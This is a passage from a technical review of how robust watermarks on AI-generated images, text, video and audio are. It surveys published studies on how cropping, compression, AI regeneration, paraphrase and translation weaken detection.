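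The hardest test combined halving the brightness, cropping to half the area and compressing as a JPEG at quality 40. Pixel Seal kept 91% of its bits and Video Seal 1.0 kept 69%. InvisMark kept 94%, but its payload is only 94 bits. If the errors are independent, then with an ideal error-correcting code Pixel Seal could reliably carry about 144 bits through these edits and InvisMark about 63.

Much of Pixel Seal's robustness comes from training on pictures close to the size people use. A common approach is to train on 256-by-256-pixel pictures and then enlarge the mark to fit. When Souček and colleagues trained their own model at that fixed size, its accuracy on photographs after the combined edits fell from 94% to 68%. They compare Pixel Seal only with publicly available systems, not SynthID-O, so there is no direct way to rank the two.

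Many newer systems still have trouble with small rotations. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) reports accuracy under 46 test conditions. Five configurations read more than 99% of their bits correctly after JPEG compression at quality 50 but less than 56% after a 10-degree rotation. Others read at most 72% correctly after the same compression but more than 95% after the rotation.

### What each kind of edit damages

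*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* classifies edits by what they do to the mark. Compression and blurring reduce its amplitude, cropping and rotation misalign it with the detector's pattern, and regeneration replaces the pixel values that held it.

The paper then measures three limits in the design described earlier, where each bit has its own square block of the picture. The pictures are 256 by 256 pixels, and the payloads range from 64 to 16,384 bits. The encoder and decoder were trained without edits, so the marks are much more fragile than Pixel Seal's, but the effect of each edit is easy to isolate.

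One limit on the mark's robustness is alignment. Halving a picture's brightness and cropping it to half its area change the pixel values by about the same amount (a PSNR of about 12 dB). With a 64-bit payload, the bit error rate was 0.01% after darkening and 49% after cropping. Over 31 edits, the size of the change to the picture had practically no correlation with the damage to the payload (−0.06).

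Larger blocks tolerate more movement, as these error rates show:

| Payload | Block width | Unedited | Rotation by 10° | Crop to 80% of the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 32 pixels | <0.1% | 22% | 18% |
| 256 bits | 16 pixels | <0.1% | 44% | 37% |
| 1,024 bits | 8 pixels | <0.1% | 49% | 46% |
| 16,384 bits | 2 pixels | <0.1% | 50% | 50% |

Rotating the image by 10 degrees moves the midpoint of each edge by about 22 pixels, which is less than the width of a 32-pixel block but 11 times the width of a 2-pixel one. Spare room does make the mark more robust here, because a designer who settles for a short message can give each bit a larger area.

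To check that the block size matters rather than the payload, the experimenters put four bits in each 8-pixel block. The error rate after rotation hardly changed, but this is weak evidence because the rate was already close to 50%. Training the decoder on rotated pictures didn't solve the problem either. Even for a 5-degree rotation, which was within the training range, errors only fell from 2.1% to 1.8%. The paper concludes that such designs need a separate way to restore alignment.

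JPEG compression at quality 75 made 29% of the bits wrong, even with the 64-bit payload. Training the decoder on compressed pictures while keeping the encoder fixed raised the error rate to 40%. The decoder was capable of learning, since training it on blur and colour changes reduced the error rate under salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) from 40% to 8%. The paper attributes the failure to the encoder, which had never been trained on compressed pictures and so put the mark in detail that compression discards and no decoder can recover. Pixel Seal, which trains its encoder and decoder together on compressed pictures, loses only about 2% of its bits to compression.

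The third limit concerns the strength of the mark. A designer can normally increase it after training, which makes the mark more robust but also more visible. With 64 bits, making the mark 50% stronger reduced the errors after JPEG compression from 29% to 25% and lowered the PSNR by 3.5 dB. With 16,384 bits, this adjustment no longer works. Making the mark 25% stronger raised the error rate on *unedited* pictures from under 0.1% to 2.7%, and making it 25% weaker raised the rate to 13%. A stronger mark can be harder to read partly because pixel values can't go below 0 or above 255, so some of the added signal is lost.

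These figures come from a single family of networks. Pixel Seal's results show that better training can overcome much of the damage from compression and moderate crops. But such training works only if some trace of the mark remains in the edited picture.

### When an AI model redraws the picture

The large number of values in a picture protects a mark only if each value keeps some part of it. With the simple pattern of plus and minus one, heavy noise lowered the z-score only from 8.9 to 7.9, because every contribution was still in the sum. If instead only a share $\rho$ of the mark remains in each value, the expected score is

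$$z = \rho\,\sqrt{N}\,\frac{a}{\sigma}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the score falls to 0.9, and a picture with 100 times as many values would bring it back to 8.9. With $\rho = 0$, the expected score is zero for a picture of any size.

Regeneration can bring $\rho$ close to zero. The model generates new pixel values that suit the scene, and nothing requires them to reproduce the tiny deviations in the old ones. Paraphrasing does the same to a text by replacing the words whose selection carried the mark. According to Lee and Cho's *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026), a 2024 proof by Zhao, Zhang and others shows that regeneration removes any mark consisting of a limited change to the pixel values.

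Early experiments found that many marks were lost when AI regenerated the image. Barman, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Brittleness of AI-Generated Image Watermarking Techniques*, tested six marks against "visual paraphrases", new pictures that show much the same scene as the original. Detectors found at least 99% of the marks before the attack, 85% to 97% after JPEG compression, and 23% to 52% after the mildest paraphrase. They found 19% to 39% at the level of change that five human raters most often considered acceptable.

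At the strongest level the figure was 3% to 12%, but by then the new picture kept little of the original, so the loss of the mark is unsurprising. The milder levels are more informative, because the raters still accepted many of those pictures. Barman and colleagues took each detection threshold from the paper that introduced the mark instead of fixing a common false positive rate, so the six marks can be compared only roughly.

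People also regenerate pictures when they ask an AI editor to change something, even if they aren't trying to remove the watermark. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary text-guided edits to pictures carrying one of three marks: VINE, TrustMark or SleeperMark. After edits with a large editor from 2025, detectors found only 16% to 75% of the marks at a false positive rate of 1%. Detection depended heavily on the editor. On pictures of churches, for example, SleeperMark's detection rate was 99.9% with an older editor and 33.9% with the newer one.

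In one of these tests, on pictures of bedrooms, the decoder for VINE read 60% of the bits correctly. By Shannon's formula, a message with 40% of its bits wrong can reliably carry information equal to only about 3% of its length. Training the decoder on up to 3,200 edited pictures didn't recover the marks, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the edit had erased the information. The failed training doesn't prove that nothing was left, but it suggests that changing the detector won't easily fix the problem.

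Retraining the editor to make the same edits while preserving the mark worked much better, raising detection to between 97.8% and 100%. The new pictures stayed close to those from the original editor, so it could make the requested changes without removing the mark. This could protect pictures on a service that wants to keep watermarks, but someone trying to remove one can use a different editor.

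Later AI editors may damage watermarks more. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* points out that JPEG compression can only get so severe, whereas regeneration becomes more effective as generative models improve. But an editor that copies the untouched parts of a picture more faithfully might preserve more of the mark. Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID-Image robust to weak, off-the-shelf regeneration models, but they give no detection rates for this.

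### Marks tied to layout, starting noise or meaning

A mark in a diffusion model's starting noise affects the overall layout of the picture, which a redrawn version tends to keep. Lee and Cho tested eight marks of this type with five AI editors. They took 100 captions and made five kinds of edit for each, such as swapping an object, the background or the style. The false positive rate was nominally 1%. They also measured detection after one further distortion, averaged over seven types that included JPEG compression, blurring and mild regeneration. The ranges below cover the five editors:

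| Mark | Found right after the edit | Found after a further distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| Pseudorandom code | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark, Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99–100% |

When one AI editor made five changes in a row, detection of Tree-Ring fell from 98% to 6%, while the detectors for five other watermarks still found the mark in every image. This is strong evidence that a watermark can survive AI editing if the editor keeps much of the original picture.

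However, detection rates can stay high even when the signal has weakened. For the six marks where Lee and Cho could measure it, the first of those edits shrank the gap between the scores of marked and unmarked pictures to between 56% and 70% of its original size. For Gaussian Shading, the detector needs only 147 of 256 bits to be right, 19 more than guessing would give on average, so finding the mark in every picture doesn't mean that its message is still readable.

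Barman and colleagues had found Gaussian Shading in only 38% of pictures at the level that raters accepted most often. The most likely reason for the difference is that a visual paraphrase redraws the whole scene, while an editor is meant to change only what was requested. The two studies also used different detection thresholds.

It isn't clear exactly why these marks survive editing. *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (2026) argues that the link between a picture and its starting noise can't fully explain it, and says that exactly what carries the mark is unresolved.

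These marks also have drawbacks. ZoDiac, like Tree-Ring, carries no message, and it takes 45 to 256 seconds to mark one picture, according to *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*. A mark with a message usually assigns its bits to particular positions in the starting noise, which brings back the problem of alignment. The seven distortions in Lee and Cho's test don't include cropping or rotation. The pseudorandom code of Gunn and colleagues was among the marks that did well in that test, but it failed completely in the crop test described in the previous section.

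HSTR and HSQR reduce this weakness by putting the mark in the centre of the noise array. *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* reports that both remain accurate under heavy cropping, while RingID, which spreads its pattern over the whole array, loses much of its accuracy. Presumably a crop that cut off the centre would still remove the mark. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* argues that message length generally conflicts with resistance to movement, because a long message needs many distinct positions, while a mark that withstands movement must not depend on position.

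Another approach ties the mark to what the picture shows. In *SLICE* (2026), the detector uses an AI model to identify the content and works out from this what the starting noise should have been. Rotating a picture doesn't change what it shows, and the detector was right in 100% of cases after rotation, 99.0% after JPEG compression and 94.1% after changes in brightness.

A mark that depends on the content is vulnerable to edits that change the content. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) tests such a mark by replacing the main subject, the scene or the action in 180 pictures. After these edits, the detector recognised 22% to 26% of the marked pictures it had found before, compared with 95% after a background cleanup. The nominal false positive rate was 20%, so the detector flagged the edited pictures hardly more often than it would be expected to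 flag unmarked ones. The loss isn't necessarily a defect, because a mark that survived the replacement of the main subject could wrongly suggest that the new scene came from the original generator.

*PECCVAI*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, proposes putting the mark in regions whose meaning stays stable when a model redraws the picture, a process called visual paraphrasing. It reports that these marks survive the process considerably better than existing ones.

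### Pictures with little room for a mark

Google's robustness test used only photographs, which Gowal and colleagues consider the most likely source of misinformation. A mark is also much easier to hide in a photograph than in a logo, line drawing or other flat picture, because grain and texture cover small changes. A faint tint that is unnoticeable in a colour photograph can stand out in a black-and-white picture.

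Standard research collections contain few pictures of this kind, so automatic measures of visibility can be very inaccurate for them. The early version of Video Seal had the highest PSNR in Souček and colleagues' comparison, 53.7 dB, but a model trained on user studies gave it a visibility score of 1.07, on a scale where 1 means that 75% of viewers would notice the difference. The mark leaves most of the picture almost untouched but adds small, conspicuous blobs, which barely affect an average over all the pixels.

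Pixel Seal reduces the mark in smooth areas and concentrates it along edges, where people are less likely to see it. Without this step, its accuracy on photographs after the combined edits rises from 94% to 97%, but the mark's visibility score rises from 0.44 to 1.34. A logo or a line drawing has few edges, which leaves little space for a mark concentrated there. In the example with plus and minus one, if only 5% of the values could change and the detector counted only those, the z-score would fall from 8.9 to 2.0.

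A flat picture has plenty of capacity for a watermark if nobody edits it, as Petrov and colleagues showed with a plain grey picture. But changes small enough to stay invisible on a flat background are also easy to erase. For example, saving a logo with a limited palette can turn each nearly uniform area back into a single colour.

Gowal and colleagues found that requiring the mark to be invisible in such pictures makes the whole system less robust. One remedy is to use simple statistics to identify nearly uniform images and leave them unmarked. They compare this to the way a watermarking scheme automatically leaves text with no entropy unmarked. Their visibility study included sketches, greyscale photographs and images in almost a single colour, but the detection rate of 99.98% applies only to photographs.

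## Experiments on text: editing, paraphrase and translation

Correcting a few words does little harm to a text watermark, but thoroughly rewriting or translating a passage of a few hundred words usually leaves too little of the mark to detect. The mark is easier to detect in longer texts because even a weak trace adds up over enough words. Some newer schemes are designed to avoid the problem by marking a sentence's meaning instead of its wording.

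### Detection in unedited text

Most later studies compare their results with SynthID-Text, the tournament-sampling mark that Google uses in Gemini. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri and colleagues marked answers from three small open chat models to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human answers. They then varied the length of the text and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Both determine how much entropy the mark can use. At equal length, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than keyed sampling, and the difference was largest at low temperatures.

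Other groups have published detection rates for the open-source version. Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SAMark*, found the mark in 99% to 100% of unedited texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, found it in all 200 of their 200-token texts, with no false positives among 200 unmarked ones. Both groups used base models, which tend to have more entropy because they haven't been trained as chat assistants. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), which used a less favourable set-up, reports detecting only about 20% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 5.4% of unmarked ones. Detection rates therefore depend as much on the model and settings as on the scheme.

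Sander and colleagues at Meta dispute Google's ranking. They report that TextSeal, which builds on keyed sampling, is easier to detect than SynthID-Text at any given level of variety in the answers. Part of the disagreement may come from the detectors, since Google's is trained on examples of marked and unmarked text, while Meta's uses statistical tests with a calculated false positive rate.

### How edits weaken the signal

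In Google's experiments, the seed for each token depends on the four tokens before it. The detector can score a token correctly only if all five are unchanged. If edits change a share $q$ of the tokens at random, and the seed depends on the previous $h$ tokens, the share of the signal that survives is

$$\rho = (1-q)^{h+1}.$$

With a fifth of the tokens changed and a window of four, $\rho$ is $0.8^5$, or about a third. The z-score falls by the same factor. Since the z-score grows with the square root of the length, the text has to be $1/\rho^2$ times as long to make up for the loss:

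| Tokens changed | Signal left, window of one | Length needed | Signal left, window of four | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1.5× | 59% | 2.9× |
| 20% | 64% | 2.4× | 33% | 9.3× |
| 30% | 49% | 4.2× | 17% | 35× |
| 50% | 25% | 16× | 3% | about 1,000× |

If 30% of the signal survives, for example, the text must be about 11 times as long. A mark that needed 200 tokens, or half a page, now needs about 2,200 tokens, or five and a half pages.

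Images follow the same square law, but it is much easier to make an image large enough to satisfy it. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels that has lost 70% of its signal would have to grow to about 850 by 850 pixels, which is still smaller than an ordinary phone photograph. Text is harder to lengthen, because people rarely write five pages when half a page is enough.

Real edits are seldom spread at random. Replacing one 20-token sentence in a 200-token text changes 10% of the tokens but spoils only about 24 scores, which leaves 88% of the signal. Changing 20 tokens scattered through the text would leave 59%. Light copy-editing throughout a text can therefore weaken the mark more than replacing a whole sentence.

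The figures in Rijo's report on OpenAI's text mark fit this arithmetic. The share of passages detected falls from about 80% to 17% when a quarter of the words change. At a false positive rate of 1%, this corresponds to the typical z-score falling from 3.2 to about 1.4, so about 43% of the signal survives, close to the 42% the formula gives for a window of two tokens.

One remedy is to shorten the window. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, tested a green-list scheme with windows of one, two and four tokens, and the one-token window kept the most signal after word replacement and after paraphrase. But a short window makes it easier for an observer to work out which words the key favours after a given token.

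Another option is to make the seeds independent of the preceding words. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, match the text to a long keyed sequence of random numbers, and the detector searches for the best alignment. With two base models, 35 tokens were enough for reliable detection (p ≤ 0.01), even after random edits to 40% to 50% of the tokens. With Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, only about a quarter of responses were detectable at that threshold, though their median length was around 100 tokens.

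The alignment search is also slow. In Luan and colleagues' tests it took 24 seconds to check a 500-token text, while the green-list detectors took less than 0.3 seconds.

### Word replacement, quotation and translation

Han and colleagues tested SynthID-Text against four kinds of change, using 200 marked and 200 unmarked texts of 200 tokens for each test. The texts came from language models with 1.3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The team also built SynGuard, which combines SynthID-Text with a second mark. For this mark, an additional network favours certain next words based on the meaning of the text so far. Rewording that keeps the meaning should lead to similar preferences, so some of the second mark should survive.

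The table compares the two schemes under the harshest paraphrase and word replacement in the study, and one setting each of the other changes:

| Change | SynthID-Text: marks found | SynthID-Text: false positives | SynGuard: marks found | SynGuard: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nominally 70% of words replaced | 82% | 3.5% | 96% | 3% |
| Placed in ten times as much human text | 99.5% | 53% | 98.5% | 22.5% |
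| Paraphrase | 89.5% | 23% | 90% | 5% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 67.5% | 22.5% | 68% | 7% |

SynGuard raises the F1 score by an average of 11.1%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the share of flagged texts that are marked. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts, a detector that flags everything scores 0.667, so SynthID-Text's score of 0.711 after the Chinese translation is close to useless. SynGuard scores 0.777 after the same translation.

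Han and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each test to give the best F1. This hides much of the damage to detection, since no operator could accept 23% false positives. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, we estimate that at a false positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text would detect about 37% of the paraphrased texts and 13% of those translated through Chinese. SynGuard would detect about 73% and 35%. On this measure, the second mark helps more than the F1 scores suggest.

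The main drawback is computing time, which rose from 6.1 to 12.9 seconds per text in Han and colleagues' test. They prove that the mark stays detectable with high probability after any change that preserves the meaning, assuming that the additional network gives a reworded text nearly the same scores as the original. In the Chinese test, SynGuard's detector still missed about a third of the marked texts, so that assumption is too optimistic for real translation.

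Detection after word replacement is better than the nominal replacement rate would predict. If 70% of the tokens had changed, a four-token window would leave only $0.3^5$, or 0.2%, of the signal, and detection would be little better than chance. Many of the nominal replacements probably left the word unchanged, since some words have no suitable synonym and the language model that fills each gap can choose the original word again.

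Placing a marked passage in a longer document doesn't alter the passage, but the surrounding text adds noise to the score. With ten times as much unmarked text as marked text, the z-score falls by a factor of $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3. A detector can recover most of this loss by searching for the part of the document with the strongest signal. Sander and colleagues report that TextSeal still detects marked passages with high confidence when other text dilutes them tenfold.

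The search makes it more likely that some passage will score high by chance. A 2,200-token document has about 2.4 million possible passages, so keeping false positives to one in 100,000 documents requires raising the z-score threshold from 4.3 to at most 6.8. In a 200-token passage, only a strong mark can reach that threshold.

Translation did the most damage in Han and colleagues' tests, but the amount depended on the language. On the same assumption about bell curves, SynthID-Text's detection rate would be about 13% after translation through Chinese, 20% through French, 35% through Italian and 55% through Japanese. The quality of the translator also matters, probably because a better one brings back more of the original wording. SynGuard found 68% to 83% of the marks after translation with a small model that covers 200 languages, and 90% to 93% with Google Translate, at similar or lower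 false positive rates.

These tests translate each text back into English. A text left in the second language keeps almost none of its original tokens, apart from names and numbers, so a mark in its word choices is unlikely to survive. This can happen in ordinary use, for example when someone drafts a notice in English with a chatbot and publishes it in Spanish.

### Paraphrase tests since 2023

Early results on paraphrase were encouraging. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and a specialised paraphrasing model rewrite texts with a green-list mark. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, where random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC stayed above 0.85 with 200 tokens and above 0.9 with 600.

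Volunteers also rewrote marked texts by hand to try to remove the mark. They weakened it more than the machines did, but the detector could still usually find it after about 800 tokens, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

The mark survived because people and models reuse phrases when they paraphrase. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give a formula for how much text a weak trace requires. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and the words in a text are green $1+\varepsilon$ times as often as chance predicts, the length needed to reach a z-score of $z$ is

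$$T = \frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\gamma\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Most of the experiments used $\gamma = 0.25$. Detection after 800 tokens then implies that about 31.5% of the tokens were still green, compared with 25% in unmarked text. If only 27.5% were green, detection would require about 5,400 tokens.

This is strong evidence against the claim that text cannot carry a robust mark. Given enough words, the detector can find a mark that people have deliberately tried to remove. But even a long text may not have enough words left after paraphrasing. GPT-3.5 shortened 600-token texts to about 300 tokens on average when it rewrote them.

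Luan and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 with GPT-3.5 and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Before any rewriting, their green-list detector found 99.4% of 200-token texts at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. At a more lenient rate of 1%, it still found more than 85% of sufficiently long texts after synonyms had replaced 30% of the eligible words, but fewer than 10% of texts after a paraphrase by either model. None of the schemes they tested, which didn't include SynthID-Text, remained reliably detectable.

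Huo and colleagues did test SynthID-Text, using GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite and translate the texts. The stricter rewrite kept less of the original wording than the plain one. The table gives the share of marked texts found at a false positive rate of 1%, as a range over two language models and two collections of text:

| Mark | Unedited | Plain rewrite | Stricter rewrite | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
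| SynthID-Text | 99–100% | 24–44% | 10–25% | 13–53% |
| Keyed sampling | 99–100% | 25–42% | 12–17% | 30–59% |
| Green list | 100% | 56–78% | 27–46% | 54–67% |

The SynthID-Text figures after a plain rewrite and after translation agree well with the estimates from Han and colleagues' data, although the models and texts differed. They imply a typical z-score of about 1.6 to 2.2 after the plain rewrite. To reach 4.5, a text would have to be four to eight times as long, if the rewriter treated the longer text the same way.

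The green list survives better partly because it can distort the model's choices, which lowers the quality of the writing somewhat. When GPT-4.1-mini ranked unmarked text and nine marked versions by quality, it placed the green-list text on average 0.75 to 0.91 places below the unmarked text, and SynthID-Text slightly above the unmarked text.

Much of the difference between the 2023 results and those for newer AI models comes from how the studies measured detection, so it doesn't by itself show that newer models have overtaken the earlier results. If the detection scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to finding only about 30% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. At that false positive rate, Huo and colleagues' green list did better in 2026 than the AUC figures from 2023 would suggest.

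The choice of rewriting model can't fully explain the differences in results either, because Luan and colleagues got weaker results than the 2023 study even with GPT-3.5. Their texts were answers from an instruction-trained model and probably had less entropy than the base-model texts of Huo and colleagues, so the watermark would have been weaker even before rewriting.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* reports the largest loss, with paraphrasing removing the SynthID-Text mark from 58 of 59 texts. These 59 were the few texts in which the detector had found the mark before paraphrasing, so the result is little evidence of how well the mark survives in texts that start with a strong signal.

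A text may also be paraphrased several times. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tests detection after up to eight successive paraphrases, on texts of 300 to 1,500 tokens. If each paraphrase kept 60% of the remaining signal, less than 2% would be left after eight, and a text of ordinary length would be too short to make up for the loss.

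### Marks tied to meaning

A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning of a text, so a mark that depends on meaning has a better chance of surviving. Most such schemes, including SeqMark, work on whole sentences. The language model generates candidate sentences until the meaning of one falls in a region that the key permits.

Many of these schemes still depend on the order of the sentences. Some derive the permitted region from the previous sentence, and others assign a different region to each position. Paraphrasing a whole paragraph may merge, split or reorder sentences, so that the detector checks them against the wrong regions. *AliMark* (2026) deals with this by trying several alignments and keeping the highest z-score. The extra tries require a higher threshold, as in the search for marked passages.

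Huo and colleagues' scheme, SAMark, does not depend on sentence order. The key defines two directions in the space of meanings, and each splits the space in half. For each answer, the system picks one side of each split at random. It then drafts 64 candidates for every sentence and chooses among those that lie on the chosen side of both splits. It favours sentences far from the boundaries, because a paraphrase could easily push a borderline one across. The detector checks whether the sentences in a text lie mostly on the same sides.

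After the stricter rewrite, detection rates were 73% to 90% for SAMark's texts and 28% to 58% for those of PMark, an earlier sentence-level scheme. After translation into another language and back, SAMark's rate was 82% to 88%. Image marks tied to a picture's layout show a similar advantage after AI editing. In both media, a mark survives better when it is in something that the rewriting or redrawing model tends to preserve.

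Sentence marks take a lot of computation, though. SAMark generates about 47 tokens for every token it outputs, and the other sentence-level schemes in the comparison generate 50 to 65. Sander and colleagues left semantic marks out of their own comparison because they need an additional network to analyze the text's meaning, which makes them harder to deploy.

A short text also has few sentences, perhaps ten in a passage of 200 tokens. If each sentence provides one yes-or-no test, an unmarked text has one chance in 1,024 of passing all ten, so even requiring a perfect score can't bring the false positive rate below about 0.1%. Testing two directions per sentence helps, but a word-by-word mark still allows many more tests on the same passage.

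False positives are harder to control for another reason. SAMark's detector has no record of which sides the generator chose, so it treats the sides where most sentences lie as the chosen ones. The sentences of an unmarked text on one narrow subject may also lie mostly on the same sides, because their meanings are similar. Such a text could score high under many keys. The operator therefore has to set the threshold from sample texts, as with image detectors, and loses the guaranteed false-positive rate that a word-counting detector can provide for any writer.

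Word-by-word detectors can come close to that guarantee in practice, but not all do. Luan and colleagues ran three green-list detectors on a million unmarked texts at a nominal rate of one false positive in 100,000, so each should have produced about 10. Two produced 6 and 10, but the third produced 136.

The effect of sentence marks on quality is hard to judge. Restricting every sentence to one region of meaning makes a model more likely to repeat itself. Without filters against repetition, 29% of four-word sequences in SAMark's output were repeats, compared with 5% with them. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini chose SAMark's text over the unmarked version in 82% of direct comparisons, but ranked it below the unmarked version on average when ranking ten versions together. Such inconsistent automated judgments can't establish whether readers would notice a difference.

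Even a sentence-level watermark depends on recognisable sentences. *SemField* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which the rewrite destroys all sentence structure and aims to keep only the document's overall meaning. A faithful summary does much the same and may leave the detector only a few sentences to examine.

### Marking a finished text by rephrasing it

An image system can add a mark to any finished photograph. The closest equivalent for text is to have a language model rephrase an existing passage and mark its word choices as it writes. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, tested this on novels, Wikipedia articles and computer code. The method worked well on the novels and articles but poorly on code, where small changes can stop a program from working.

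One example is a passage from Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, which an open model with three billion parameters paraphrased using a keyed-sampling watermark. Only about one in 60,000 unmarked texts would score as high on the watermark test by chance. The paraphrase also scored high on an automatic measure of similarity to the original, at 0.904 out of 1. But Scrooge's pun that there is "more of gravy than of grave" about the ghost became "more of gristle than of flesh", and a crumb of cheese disappeared from the list of foods. The paraphrase tells the same story but would not pass as Dickens's text.

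Larger models preserved the meaning better but left weaker marks, because they were more certain of how to rephrase each sentence. Only small models could produce the strongest marks, so it is hard to get a faithful version and a robust mark together. The Gemma 3 models had so little entropy that even the smallest could hardly produce a strong mark.

The loss of meaning also varied by language. On Wikipedia passages of 400 to 600 tokens, with a model of eight billion parameters at a temperature of 1.0, the results were:

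| Language | Typical chance of such a score in unmarked text | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 in 6,500 | 0.954 |
| Spanish | 1 in 26,000 | 0.940 |
| French | 1 in 640 | 0.937 |
| Russian | 1 in 95,000 | 0.888 |

Raising the temperature to 1.2 made all four marks much stronger, but the similarity for Russian fell to 0.836. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that the model is less flexible in languages that made up less of its training data, though the similarity measure may also be less accurate for those languages.

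The English result implies, by the formula for keyed sampling, that the model had at most about 0.25 nats of entropy per token. The everyday answers in Meta's other tests had roughly 0.6 nats or more. The models differ, but a lower figure makes sense because a model that has to preserve an existing meaning has fewer words to choose from than one writing freely.

Scoring only the high-entropy words helped little. Fernandez and colleagues found that leaving out the more predictable words improved detection by more than 5% on at least half of the texts in only a minority of settings, and the typical gain in those settings never exceeded 20%. One difficulty is that the detector doesn't have the original passage. The rephrasing model may have given one word nearly all the probability because the original was part of its input, while the detector's model, which has only the rephrased version, spreads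 the probability over many words. The detector can therefore give weight to positions where the rephrasing model had almost no likely alternatives.

More computation during rephrasing helped more. Beam search, which develops several versions of a passage in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, gave better text for the same strength of mark in every scheme that allowed it. Keyed sampling can't use beam search because the key already fixes each choice, but it gave the best results when the model sampled words in the ordinary way.

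Long documents had plenty of room for a mark. The main difficulty was getting the model to rephrase them without summarising. When given a 4,000-token excerpt whole, the model returned a version 70% as long. When it worked in blocks of 500 tokens, with the preceding blocks as context, the version was 86% as long, the mark was far stronger, and the similarity rose from 0.84 to 0.91.

Even the best rephrasing changes a text much more than post-hoc marking changes a photograph. Pixel-based systems such as Video Seal typically alter each colour value by a level or two and leave everything in the picture recognisable. Rephrasing replaces much of the wording, which makes it unsuitable for contracts, quotations and poems.

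## Tests of the explanation on audio, video and computer code

If room for unseen change and freedom of choice explain why a robust mark is easier to hide in an image than in a text, they should also predict how robust marks are in other media. Video has far more values than a picture, and a few seconds of sound have about as many as a small picture. A computer program allows less choice of tokens than an essay. The predicted order, from most to least robust, is therefore video, images, audio, prose and code. This order is roughly right for everyday edits, but it fails when an AI model resynthesises the sound.

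### Video

Ten seconds of high-definition video (1920 by 1080 pixels at 30 frames per second) contain about 1.9 billion colour values, some 2,400 times as many as a 512 by 512 picture. If every frame carries the same mark and is damaged independently, averaging over the 300 frames multiplies the z-score by $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17. By this measure, video should be the easiest medium to mark.

Video should still beat images, but by much less than a factor of 17, mainly because of compression. Uncompressed, the clip would need about 1.5 billion bits per second, so a stream of 5 million bits per second keeps one bit in 300. Video codecs, the programs that compress and restore video, predict each frame from its neighbours and store a coarsely rounded version of the difference. Rounding tends to erase a faint pattern in every frame, so the damage isn't independent from one frame to the next.

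Video has no clear advantage over still images for hiding a robust mark. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* tested Meta's Pixel Seal on both, requiring it to keep at least 95% of its bits after ordinary compression, even on the worst group of images or the worst clip. On still images, Pixel Seal passed at a strength setting of 0.15, with a PSNR of 48.3 dB. On video, it failed at 0.2, keeping only 94.9% of its bits in a clip of a running crowd, and passed at 0.4, with a PSNR of 40.1 dB. The extra frames didn't allow a fainter mark in this test, though it used only six clips of 2.5 seconds, and the two kinds of compression may not be equally harsh.

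In November 2025 Meta described meeting the same problem when marking video on its platforms, which it does partly to identify AI-generated clips and partly to establish who posted a video first. Its first version raised the data rate needed for a given picture quality by about 20%, because a codec can't predict the watermark's pattern from neighbouring frames and has to use extra bits to preserve it. Meta reduced this increase by marking only selected frames, with little effect on how accurately the detector read the mark. Many of the frames therefore didn't need a mark, as the prediction implies. Meta also saw visible flaws in videos that scored well on automatic quality measures, and had people inspect the results before settling on a design.

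Heavier compression eventually removes the mark. H.264, a widely used video codec, has a setting called CRF that gives smaller files at higher values. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) tested three clips. The mark survived at CRF 23 and 28, but at CRF 32 the detector could verify it in only one clip. A file at CRF 30 is 8.3% of its size at CRF 0, according to *SKeDA* (2026), but a mark added while a model generates the video can still be read well at that setting.

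Cropping and rotation cause the same loss of synchronisation in video as in still images, and video can also lose its alignment in time. After a small rotation, the phase-coding mark was read no better than chance, but a detector that searched for the angle recovered every bit at rotations of up to 2 degrees. A variant that could withstand cropping was lost when the frame rate changed from 30 to 24 frames per second.

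### Audio

One channel of CD-quality sound has 44,100 samples per second, so 4.5 seconds contain about as many values as a 256 by 256 color picture. Listeners also miss small changes, because loud sounds mask quieter ones close to them in pitch. Audio marks should therefore survive noise and compression about as well as marks in a small picture. Changes of speed should cause more trouble, because they stretch the signal and misalign the detector.

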